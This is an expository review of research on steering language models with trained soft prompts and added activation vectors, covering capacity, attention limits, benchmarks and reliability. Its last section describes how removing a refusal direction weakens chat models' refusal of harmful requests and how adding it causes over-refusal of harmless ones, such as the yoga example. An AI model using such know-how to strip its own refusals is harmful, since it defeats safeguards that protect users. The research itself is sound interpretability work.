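Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained a separate vector for combining behaviours. They began with one vector for each of 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish, using 10 to 50 words or writing in capitals. For each behaviour, they ran the same frozen model once with the instruction in words and once with the vector in its place, and trained the vector to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities. The target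 was therefore the model's own response to the instruction, so this training cannot teach a behaviour that the model cannot produce when asked.

They then froze those vectors and trained one more, written <and>, which goes between two of them after the question. The training pairs came from 11 of the behaviours. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every constraint when at least one behaviour came from the other four.

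| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors side by side | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Vectors joined by the ordinary word "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Vectors joined by the trained <and> | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 44.8% | 17.6% |

The trained <and> also worked for three behaviours at once, although it was trained only on pairs. This suggests that it represents something general about combining requests, which the model presumably learned from the many examples in its training text. The vectors' advantage over written instructions did not hold in every model. For two behaviours, Llama3-8B scored 67.0% with vectors and 67.8% with instructions, and Gemma3-4B scored 37.4% and 39.9%. Using both together worked best in most of the models.

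### Two numbers per position

Wu and colleagues went further and asked whether each vector in a soft prompt needs as many independent numbers as the model has coordinates. In their method, ULPT, each of n positions gets a short vector z with r numbers, and r can be as low as 2. A fixed random matrix P with r rows and d columns, where d is the model's width, stretches z to full length. Two further trained vectors, a scale s and a shift b, then adjust the result, so coordinate j of the vector that enters the model is

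eⱼ = (zP)ⱼ × sⱼ + bⱼ

If r = 2, d = 3, and the rows of P are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), then z = (2, −1) gives zP = (2, −1, 3). With s = (1, 2, 1) and b = (0, 1, −1), the model receives (2, −1, 2). Training never changes P, and a program can regenerate it from a single stored random seed.

The headline figure of two numbers per position leaves out s and b. A blog post about the method, *ULPT*, even describes the short vectors as the only thing that anyone trains. But s and b each have d numbers, which all positions share, so the full count is nr + 2d. For T5-base, an older Google model with d = 768, a prompt of 100 positions has

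100 × 2 + 2 × 768 = 1,736

trained numbers, against 76,800 for an ordinary soft prompt of that length. That is the reported saving of about 98%. The short vectors account for only 200 of the 1,736, and without the other two vectors the saving would be 99.7%.

The saving also depends on prompt length. On two Llama 3.2 models, Wu and colleagues used 10 positions because longer prompts didn't help. For the smaller model, with d = 2,048, ULPT trains 20 + 4,096 = 4,116 numbers instead of 10 × 2,048 = 20,480, which saves about 80%.

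The shared shift and scale vectors also contribute much of ULPT's performance. When Wu and colleagues removed both in tests on T5-base, the training loss stayed high. Restoring only the shift lowered it substantially, especially with r = 2, and restoring only the scale lowered it less. The learned shifts were very similar across values of r, but the scales had almost nothing in common because they depend on the random matrix. ULPT is therefore closer to one full-width vector with small variations at each position than to a prompt confined to two dimensions.

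ULPT with r = 2 performed nearly as well as an ordinary soft prompt on easy tasks. It averaged 84.0 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while the soft prompt averaged 84.9. On grade-school mathematics, the smaller Llama solved 39.7% of problems with ULPT at r = 2 and 40.2% with an ordinary soft prompt. It solved 34.3% with four worked examples in plain text before each problem, so most of the final score was available without either method.

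Harder tasks needed more numbers. On four question-answering datasets, T5-base's average score rose from 68.6 with r = 2 to 72.8 with r = 256, and fine-tuning all its weights gave 74.7. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, ULPT with r = 2 scored 49.5% and an ordinary soft prompt scored 49.6%, no better than guessing. Full fine-tuning reached 61.9%. Wu and colleagues expect such methods to work better in very large models for changing style and format than for adding new capabilities, but they did not test this.

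Their theory gives little support for using only two numbers, and the evidence that two suffice for GLUE is experimental. The theory guarantees that a random projection roughly preserves the distances between n vectors if r is at least a constant times log(2n/δ)/ε², where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of failure. Even with a 50% error and a 10% chance of failure, 100 vectors require r to be about 30 times that constant.

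### How much text fits in one vector?

Plain English text uses about one byte per character, so the 4,608 bytes of a Gemma-2-2B vector could hold about 770 words. An instruction to keep answers under 50 words takes less than a hundredth of that space. A trained vector is tiny compared with a model's weights, but it has far more space than its message usually needs.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a model can actually recover from one vector. They placed one trainable vector before a text, kept the model frozen, and trained the vector for up to 5,000 steps to make the model predict that text alone. They counted a length as successful if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly, given the true tokens before each one.

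With a single vector, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from old books. The model might have seen those books in pretraining, so Kuratov and colleagues repeated the test with fan fiction published after October 2024, and the limit was the same. When they used words picked at random from a list, which knowledge of English can't help predict, the model reproduced 792 tokens.

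The limit depended on how much information a text contained, not on its length. Kuratov and colleagues added up how many bits the model needed to encode each text with and without the vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector reduced the total by about 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for the random words. The model perfectly reproduced any text that contained less information than that. For texts that contained more, the reduction stayed roughly the same. Random words reach the limit sooner because each one is harder to predict.

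That is about 7% of the 65,536 bits in the vector, and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B used 6.5% of its vector. If Gemma-2-2B resembled them, its vector would carry around 300 usable bytes. (None of this is useful for saving disk space, since the 1,568 tokens take less room as ordinary text than as a vector.)

A full substitution cipher has a key of 88 bits, so one vector in Llama-3.1-8B could hold more than fifty such keys. The 4,358-bit program that raised Olmo 3 to 72.2% in mathematics would also fit within 4,900 bits. So when a task comes down to a short table or a short text, the small size of a single trained vector doesn't rule out that training stored the answer in it. The vector is far too small, however, to store grade-school mathematics as a list of solved problems. Reciting a key is also easier than applying it, and Kuratov and colleagues tested only recitation.

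A model's weights also affect how much text it can reproduce from a vector. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, but Pythia could reproduce 160 tokens of book text and Llama 512. The difference comes from something in the models' size, architecture or pretraining. No base model contained the fan fiction, but each had a general ability to turn an unfamiliar vector into a long, specific output.

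Kuratov and colleagues also trained several vectors for the same text from different random starts. Many of these vectors were no more alike than vectors for different texts, and points on the line between two of them gave errors. A trained vector's direction may therefore reveal little about its content, and two vectors with the same effect can have a cosine similarity near zero.

### What a prefix can change in attention

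A trained vector is limited by its position as well as its capacity. Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), studied vectors placed before the input, including prefix-tuning, which supplies separate trained vectors to every layer. Their argument starts from how attention sets its weights. Each position computes a positive score for every position it can attend to, then divides each score by the total, so the weights add up to 1.

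Suppose two words have scores of 3 and 1, and so get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A prefix vector with a score of 1 raises the total from 4 to 5. The words' weights become 0.6 and 0.2, and the prefix gets the remaining 0.2. The first word still gets three times as much attention as the second, and no choice of prefix can change that ratio, because the prefix appears only in the total. In general, if position i gives the prefix a share a of its attention, its weight on every other position j becomes

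A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − a)Aᵢⱼ

and the output of the attention head changes from t to

t′ = a·Ws + (1 − a)t

where s is the prefix vector and W is the matrix that turns each position's vector into what attention passes on. If the two words pass on the values 10 and 2, the original output is 8. A prefix that passes on 20 changes it to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 8 = 10.4. The input affects how strongly the prefix pulls, through a, but the vector Ws that it pulls towards is always the same. Fine-tuning the weights can change the scores themselves, and with them the ratio.

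Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer with a single attention head to sort numbers in ascending order, which it did by attending to the smallest numbers first. Full fine-tuning could make it sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning could not, because the head kept attending to the zeros. They also report that fine-tuning as few parameters as a prefix has can be enough to learn a new task, so the failure does not come from having too few parameters. They conclude that prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but can't teach a task that needs a new pattern of attention.

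Gaps in the argument limit how far it applies to large models. It treats the inputs to an attention layer as fixed, which is true only of the first layer. A shift in the first layer's output changes the next layer's input, and so can change its attention scores. The argument also does not cover soft prompts placed after the input, as Petrov and colleagues note. A vector in that position can attend to the question, so what it passes on in later layers depends on the question. The limit therefore applies to ULPT's prompts, which come before the question, but not to neologisms or steering tokens, which come after it.

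In the same paper, however, Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one input vector can produce any chosen sequence of tokens, or any chosen rule for answering one token with another. The vector is a lookup table that they designed the weights to read. They consider this compatible with the limit because a pretrained model's weights are not designed this way.

Petrov and colleagues later showed in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) that a prefix with enough vectors can act as a table of stored answers, as in Hsu and Lai's construction for random networks. This works because the share of attention that each prefix vector gets can vary with the input. The ratio of attention among the input's own words stays fixed, but the answer no longer has to come from those words. In the trained prefixes they examined, however, the division of attention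 among the prefix vectors hardly changed from one input to another, so gradient descent had not found the table that the theory allows. A short prefix that performs well in practice is therefore more likely to be bringing out an existing skill than storing a new one, although the proof alone doesn't establish this.

### The missing comparison with base models

The experiments that steered behaviour provide very little evidence about base models. Hewitt and colleagues, Park and colleagues, Radevski and colleagues, and Sastre and Rosá all used instruction-tuned models. Wu and colleagues identify two of their models only as Llama 3.2, which could mean base or instruction-tuned versions, and also used T5 and Bloomz, which Bloomz's developers had fine-tuned on many tasks. Only two groups clearly used base models. Kuratov and colleagues used several, including Pythia, OPT and the base versions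 of Llama 3, and Petrov and colleagues checked their attention argument in the original LLaMA.

A single input vector can therefore control a base model's output in great detail, but so far it has only made base models recite text. Training the same new word in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B would be more informative, though a failure in the base model would be hard to interpret, because the prompt "Give me a {neologism} answer" works only if the model treats it as a request. A base model might continue it as dialogue or as part of a list of questions, even if it could write short or flattering answers.

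## How well do vectors added to activations steer?

Researchers can add a vector to a model's activations without introducing it in the prompt, so they can try one in a base model that would not treat "Give me a {neologism} answer" as a request. In the instruction-tuned models that researchers usually test, though, such vectors tend to steer less well than a written instruction, and the results vary enormously with how researchers find the vector. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do.

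### Finding the vector

The difference in means needs pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour and, ideally, in nothing else. Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates the common multiple-choice version, contrastive activation addition. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The model reads it once with the short-sighted answer "(B" filled in and once with the patient answer "(A". The researcher records the activation at the letter each time and subtracts the patient one from the short-sighted one. Averaging these differences over 250 questions gives the vector. The two runs also differ in the letter, so the vector will partly represent "B rather than A" unless each letter is the short-sighted answer about equally often.

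Besides the drawback that Im and Li found, the first principal component of such differences has no preferred sign. If v is the direction of greatest variation, so is −v, and the researcher needs other evidence to decide which one strengthens the behaviour. In one test, Gröger and colleagues picked the sign that agreed with the difference in means.

To compute a task vector, a researcher records the activation at the last token of a question with and without a few worked examples of the desired behaviour before it, then takes the difference. In the same test, Gröger and colleagues used four examples and averaged over 16 questions. The activation at the last token may represent the task shown in the examples, in which case adding the vector can carry that task over to prompts without examples.

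Gradient descent can train v much as it trains a soft prompt, but v is added to the residual stream at a chosen layer instead of taking the place of a word in the input. A shift adapter trains a separate vector for each layer, all at the same time.

### Layer, position and strength

The choice of layer alone can halve a vector's effect. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested difference-in-means vectors in two instruction-tuned models. On a scale from 0 to 2, the vectors scored 0.297 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.178 at layer 20. In Gemma-2-9B, they scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31.

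The researcher must also choose which activations to record. Wu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a response, while Braun used only the answer letter. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included the answer letter, an instruction or five worked examples. No format clearly steered better than the others. Yet vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities anywhere from 0.07 to 0.86, so extracted vectors, like trained ones, can point in very different directions and work about equally well. (A low cosine similarity between a base model's vector and a tuned model's is therefore weak evidence that tuning replaced one direction with another.)

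Steering is most sensitive to the length of the added vector. When Gröger and colleagues added the difference in means at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, steering worked best with a vector 4% as long as a typical activation, scoring 0.207 on the AxBench scale. At 8%, the score fell to 0.017 because the text degenerated.

### AxBench

AxBench is the broadest comparison of steering with its alternatives. Its 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, come from the labels of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each concept, Wu and colleagues collected 72 responses from GPT-4o-mini that express it and 72 ordinary responses from the model they wanted to steer.

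They tested each method on two tasks. In detection, the method has to tell texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. The score is the chance that it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In steering, the method has to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions.

GPT-4o-mini then rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

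3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. Wu and colleagues score an answer 0 if any rating is 0, although the ordinary average of 2, 2 and 0 would be 1.33. A fluent answer that lacks the concept therefore scores 0, as does an incoherent answer that includes it. They tested each vector at 14 strengths, chose the best strength for each concept on five instructions, and reported the score on five others.

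| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. The best fine-tuning method, which trains a small input-dependent change to the activations, scored 0.741. Only ReFT-r1, a vector that Wu and colleagues trained on both tasks together, came close to fine-tuning. Prompting also improved most with a larger model, from about 0.71 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 in Gemma-2-9B, while the score for the difference in means hardly changed.

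A linear probe is a classifier, and its vector is the set of weights it learns for telling the two kinds of text apart. The vector detected concepts almost as well as any method but barely steered the model. A direction can therefore detect a concept but have little effect on the model's output, perhaps because a classifier can use any difference between the texts, including differences that later layers ignore.

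The last row is harder to explain, because this vector was trained with gradients to make the wanted responses likely. So training a vector does not guarantee that it will work. Strength may be part of the problem, since Wu and colleagues let training set this vector's length but then tested it at a range of rescaled strengths, like the others.

The choice of concepts may make steering look less effective than it is. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder's labels lean towards particular words and miss broader ideas. Vectors may be better at steering towards broader ideas.

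### Broad behaviours and exact wording

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* with SteerEval, a benchmark that specifies the same kind of behaviour at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest target might be to make the model more repetitive. The middle one would be to make it immediately restate each point in other words, and the finest would be to make it include the characters "(i.e.," in its answer. The benchmark has 72 targets across language, sentiment and personality, with 70 training questions for each.

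The scoring resembles that of AxBench but runs from 0 to 4. The table gives averages over the three subject areas for Gemma-2-9B, calculated from the detailed results. (Xu and colleagues quote slightly different averages in their discussion, such as 2.76 falling to 0.07 for the difference in means, but the pattern is the same.)

| Method | Broad | Middle | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
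| Written prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Even the difference-in-means vector did as well as a written prompt for broad aims, but it did no better than no steering for exact wording. The trained vector still had a considerable effect on exact wording. The other two models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, showed the same decline, and their trained vectors scored only about 1.0 at the finest level.

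This partly explains the low scores on AxBench and gives a first example of an extracted vector failing where another constant vector would have worked. Gemma could write "(i.e.," when asked, and the trained vector could often make it do so without being asked.

### How often steering pushes the wrong way

An average can hide a lot of failures. Braun and colleagues steered the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's attitudes and personality, using 250 questions to find each vector and 500 others to test it. They measured the margin between the model's scores for the two answers before it converts them into probabilities:

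margin = score(wanted answer) − score(unwanted answer)

Suppose steering moves the margin from −1.0 to 0.5 on one question and from 2.0 to 1.6 on another. The average change is +0.55, which looks like success, but on the second question the vector made the wanted answer less likely. (The model would still choose it, so a push in the wrong direction need not change the answer.)

On average, steering helped with all seven prompt formats. But it shifted the answers to about a third of the individual questions in the wrong direction, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the 36 sets. A share of 50% is what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour. These figures come from one-letter answers by a single, rather old model, so the exact share may not carry over to longer texts or newer models.

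The best sign that a behaviour will steer well is that its individual activation differences point in similar directions. For example, the differences (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0) have an average of (3.5, 3.5, 0), whose cosine similarity with each is 0.99. The differences (5, 0, 0) and (−3, 4, 0) are just as long, but their average is (1, 2, 0), which is less than half as long as either. Its cosine similarity with each is only 0.45, so it is a change that neither example closely matches.

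Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger average effects and pushed in the wrong direction less often for sets with higher agreement. Braun's thesis reports statistically significant correlations for both, but it uses the same model and the same 36 sets, so it is not an independent replication. It also shows that vectors for steerable behaviours stabilise with fewer examples. For most sets, the vector from 100 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the vector from 500.

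A related clue to how well a vector steers is how well it separates activations with the behaviour from those without it. For behaviours that steer badly, the two groups overlap along the vector. Braun separated them completely along a different direction, chosen by a standard statistical method for separating groups. This is little evidence that the model represents these behaviours clearly and that the difference in means misses them, because the test used the same 1,000 activations to choose the direction and to check it. Each activation has 4,096 coordinates, and with that many, some direction will separate almost any two groups of 500, even groups drawn at random.

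Braun concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but scattered differences could also mean the questions are a poor test of the behaviour, or the model has no consistent representation of it.

### The same behaviours with extracted and trained vectors

Gröger and colleagues made the most important comparison for the question of whether tuning creates capabilities, trying to produce the same behaviours with both kinds of vector. They used 18 models, 14 of them fully instruction-tuned, and nine behaviours: four styles of answer, three simple operations on the input and two arbitrary codes.

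They extracted vectors in three ways (difference in means, first principal component and task vector) and added each either at the single best layer or at every layer, which made six variants. They used 200 instructions to choose each variant's strength from five values, then tested the variant on 800 other instructions. For the trained vectors, they trained a shift adapter for 200 steps on 400 instructions.

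| Behaviour | Trained vectors | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Pirate | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Grumpy critic | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Copy the input | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Return the last word | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Copy only if a condition holds | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Cipher on the first letter | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Lookup table of 26 words | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| All nine | 0.68 | 0.17 |

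The comparison even favours extraction slightly, because Gröger and colleagues picked whichever of the six variants scored best on the 800 test instructions.

The overall figures of 0.68 and 0.17 pool different kinds of score, so they are not success rates. For French and the two personas, the score is the word overlap between the steered answer and the one the same model gave when a system prompt asked for that style, minus the overlap the unsteered model would have had. A vector that made the model talk like a pirate might therefore score low if the wording differed from the prompted answer. For bullet points, a program checks the format, and the last five behaviours require an exact match.

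Gröger and colleagues also compared the two kinds of vector on the 500 concepts of AxBench, where a model judges the answers and the choice of words matters less. The gap was just as wide, with trained vectors scoring 0.867 on Gemma-2-2B and the best extracted vector 0.207. The extracted vector's answers were more relevant to the instruction (1.73 out of 2, against 1.49), but they seldom contained the concept (0.26, against 0.97). Gröger and colleagues used shorter answers and different instructions from Wu and colleagues, but got nearly the same score for the difference in means at layer 20 (0.180, against 0.178).

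The score of 0.867 also suggests that the trained vector, which came last in AxBench, failed there at least partly because of how it was trained. Gröger and colleagues trained a vector for every layer, rather than for a single layer as Wu and colleagues had, and selected the learning rate by the steering score. With those changes, the method beat every other vector.

### What a failed vector can't show

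Testing only extracted vectors would have wrongly suggested that these models could not copy text or write French. Models that can follow instructions can usually repeat a sentence, and trained vectors made these models do so 99% of the time, but the best extracted vector worked only 7% of the time. For French, extracted vectors scored 0.01, even though the same model had written the training answers in response to a written request.

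If an extracted vector fails to bring out a capability, the model may still have it, because the vector tests only one direction, at a few layers and strengths. A model lacks a capability only if no intervention of reasonable size would bring it out. A vector can fail because the contrasting prompts never produced the behaviour, because the differences between their activations point in too many directions, or because the model's later layers respond to a different direction from the one in which the prompts differ. The base version of the toy model with two numbers has the last problem.

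If an extracted vector steers a tuned model but not its base model, tuning may have created the capability, or the base model may already have had it but needed a different vector. Training a vector for the base model would help decide between these explanations. If careful training also fails to produce a vector that works, that is much stronger evidence that the base model lacks the capability.

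A trained vector can succeed because of information that training stored in it, so its success isn't always good evidence about the model. The trained vectors scored 0.80 on the cipher and 0.86 on the lookup table, and both scores depend on keys stored this way. The extracted vector's 0.43 on the cipher suggests that even an average of activations may carry over part of a key from the examples used to compute it. Success on French is much better evidence about the model, because a few thousand numbers per layer could not supply French vocabulary and grammar if the model lacked them.

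### Controls for a claim about steering

Researchers check that a vector's direction matters, and not just its length, by adding random vectors of the same length at the same layers and confirming that the behaviour does not appear. Gröger and colleagues did this with an early checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which they were steering to answer in 42 non-Latin scripts. The model wrote most of its test answers in the intended script for 38 to 41 of the 42 scripts with trained vectors, and for none with random vectors.

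Equal length does not guarantee an equal disturbance, however. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, analyse vectors added just before the model computes its token scores. For a small vector, they show that

KL divergence ≈ ½ × variance of the changes in score

where each token counts in proportion to its original probability. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each. A vector that raises both scores by 0.1 changes nothing, because only the difference between the scores matters. Another vector of the same length might raise one score by 0.1 and lower the other by 0.1, which changes the probabilities to 55% and 45%. A random vector may thus look harmless only because it happens to have little effect on any output. A fairer control would use several random vectors and match the KL divergence as well as the length.

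Reversing the vector's sign is another easy check. If adding v makes a model more short-sighted, subtracting it should make the model more patient. If both increase short-sightedness, the cause is probably disturbing the activations, not the vector's direction. Braun steers with seven multiples of each vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fits a straight line to the average margin, so a steeper slope means more effective steering. The check works less well for behaviours without an opposite, since it is unclear what subtracting a "French" vector should do.

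Researchers also need to measure coherence and report it separately from the behaviour. Xu and colleagues found that stronger steering usually brought out more of the target concept, but beyond some point the model followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently. A single combined score can't show whether a vector failed because it had too little effect or because it made the text incoherent. This distinction matters for whether instruction tuning creates or exposes directions, because the two failures point to different faults in how a direction connects to the output. Another language model usually produces the ratings, and Xu and colleagues warn that such judges can be biased and sensitive to how their instructions are worded.

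Finally, the test prompts must be new, meaning they were not used to compute the vector or to choose its layer and strength. When many settings are tried, the best one will look good on some set of prompts by luck. The prompts also should not hint at the behaviour. Xu and colleagues rewrote their questions so that the wording would not lead the model towards the target before steering.

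## Was the direction for refusing requests there before safety training?

Researchers have more evidence about the origin of the refusal direction than about that of any other steering direction. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, usually during the same stages as the rest of instruction tuning. In some model families, researchers can find the direction in the base model and use it to make that model refuse. But this direction may represent harm more than refusal, and some of these base models were probably trained on a good deal of chatbot text.

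Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activation for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones at every layer and several token positions, then kept the vector that controlled refusal best with the smallest side effects. Adding this direction made the chat models refuse harmless requests, and removing it weakened their refusal of harmful ones. With the direction added, a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

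### A readable signal in base models

In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues asked whether safety training had created this direction or only used a direction that was already there. They ran four chat models and the corresponding base models on 128 harmful and harmless instructions and measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it.

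This shows that the direction is readable in the base model, but not that the base model uses it to refuse. As in the toy model with two numbers, the similarities would be the same even if the later layers did not use the signal. The test did not include adding the vector to the base models and reading their output.

What the signal represents is also unclear. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages mixes the harmfulness of the request with the model's upcoming refusal. A base model could easily represent harmfulness without representing refusal, because different text tends to follow a question about explosives than a question about bread, and distinguishing the two helps the model predict that text.

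### Harmfulness without refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying the mistakes of three chat models, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. Each model accepted some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, they resembled those for other accepted requests. The activations for refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position and those for other refused requests at the second.

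They extracted a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, but adding either vector could still make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness vector produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal vector 100%. The harmfulness vector was much weaker in the other two models.

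Both vectors can cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the vectors would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model to say whether the request could cause harm by answering "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the harmfulness vector changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal vector left most at "No".

The test shows fairly convincingly that the harmfulness vector changes how the model classifies a request. The evidence about the refusal vector is less clear, because "No" is a correct answer here, not a refusal. That vector may only make negative words such as "No" and "Sorry" more likely, or its effect may depend on the kind of reply the prompt asks for.

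This distinction suggests that the base-model result could also be read another way. The base models may have shared a harmfulness signal with the chat models and little else, because Arditi and colleagues measured activations on a newline straight after the instruction, without the rest of the chat template. That is close to the position where Zhao and colleagues found mostly a harmfulness signal.

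This explanation has a gap, because if the two directions are almost at right angles, a pure harmfulness signal should barely show up along the refusal direction. But the two groups defined the refusal direction differently. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, while Zhao and colleagues contrasted refused requests with accepted ones, so Arditi's direction may contain more harmfulness than Zhao's.

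Zhao and colleagues also found that further training could make a model accept harmful requests while leaving its harmfulness signal almost unchanged. Safety training may have done the reverse, attaching refusal to a harmfulness signal that was already there, but this is an inference because they tested only chat models.

### Refusals from base models

In September 2024, researchers found that base models often refuse harmful requests, contrary to what Arditi and colleagues had assumed. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion), and LLaMA 1 (7 billion), whose chat version is Vicuna. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%.

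The team made this possible by presenting each request as a user's turn in a conversation and letting the model write the assistant's turn. The Qwen base model worked with its family's chat template. The Gemma base model repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so the team replaced part of the template with a plain "assistant" label. For the LLaMA base model, they left out Vicuna's usual opening description of a helpful and polite assistant, because it could have taught the model how to behave.

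They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method misses refusals worded differently, which are probably more common in base models. It also counts answers like "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question", which have nothing to do with harm. The 48% figure is therefore rough, and they warn that small changes to a prompt can alter a base model's refusal rate considerably.

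The steering results are better evidence about the direction. The team extracted one vector from each base model and one from each chat model, using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and added both kinds to the base models. The base models then refused more than 88% of the harmful requests, with slightly different wording depending on the vector. The vectors also made the base models refuse harmless requests, even though there was much less reason to refuse those.

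A direction from a chat model can thus change the behavior of a base model that never had safety training. This is much stronger evidence than the cosine similarities. In Qwen and Gemma, the base models' own refusals also depended on the direction, so their later layers already connected it to the output. The team concluded that in these two families, safety training mostly strengthens a mechanism that formed during pretraining.

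### The model from before ChatGPT

LLaMA 1 was the exception. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, and steering could make it refuse more, but its refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. The vector from the base model often produced claims not to understand the request or to be unable to help, which the team call "incompetent refusals". The base model's ordinary refusals did not depend on the direction in the way Qwen's and Gemma's did.

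*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) distinguishes backward transfer, which moves a vector from the tuned model to its base model, from forward transfer, which moves the base model's vector to the tuned model. Forward transfer failed for LLaMA 1. Its tuned version, Vicuna, depended on its own vector to refuse requests, but not on the base model's. Tuning seems to have given Vicuna a way of refusing that the base model lacked, even though the base model could respond to Vicuna's vector.

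The difference between the families matters because LLaMA 1's web data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later, when the web already contained many chatbot refusals, and their developers may also have used instruction data or filtered out unsafe text. A base model that learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals would have the direction before its own safety training, but would have acquired it indirectly from another model's safety training. We could therefore infer little from it about what a model can learn from ordinary human text.

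LLaMA 1 shows that a model can learn some kind of refusal without chatbot text in its training data. The team also tried Pythia-12B, an older base model trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. It refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt added only user and assistant labels. Their best guess is that people online often write things like "Sorry, I can't help with that", and a base model reproduces this as a likely reply.

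Pretraining on human text can evidently teach a model to write refusals. It is less clear whether it also teaches the model to refuse because a request is harmful, since many of the refusals from LLaMA 1 and Pythia were of the incompetent kind. LLaMA 1 was also less capable than the newer models and sometimes just repeated the request. That alone, rather than the lack of chatbot text in its training data, might explain its messier results.

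### Following refusal through training

A researcher who has only a base model and a chat model can't tell when the change between them happened. The developers of the OLMo models also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive points in training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports a test of several OLMo checkpoints on 60 harmful prompts. The base checkpoint refused few of them, and the direction extracted from it had a negligible effect. The supervised fine-tuning checkpoint and all later ones refused nearly all the prompts, and the directions extracted from them were similar to the final model's.

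Supervised fine-tuning seems to have created this direction, but the test favours that result because it measures how much of a model's refusal depends on the direction, and a model that hardly refuses has little refusal to measure. The September 2024 team avoided this problem by also adding vectors to base models. Adding the tuned model's direction to the OLMo base checkpoint would show whether the checkpoint's later layers could already turn that direction into refusals.

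Once supervised fine-tuning has established the direction, later training seems to keep it. The direction became more effective in the later OLMo checkpoints, but their training differed in too many ways to attribute this to any one stage. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in four model families, refusal vectors from the fine-tuned checkpoint still steered the model after every further training method except one. The exception steered the model during training to amplify the behaviour.

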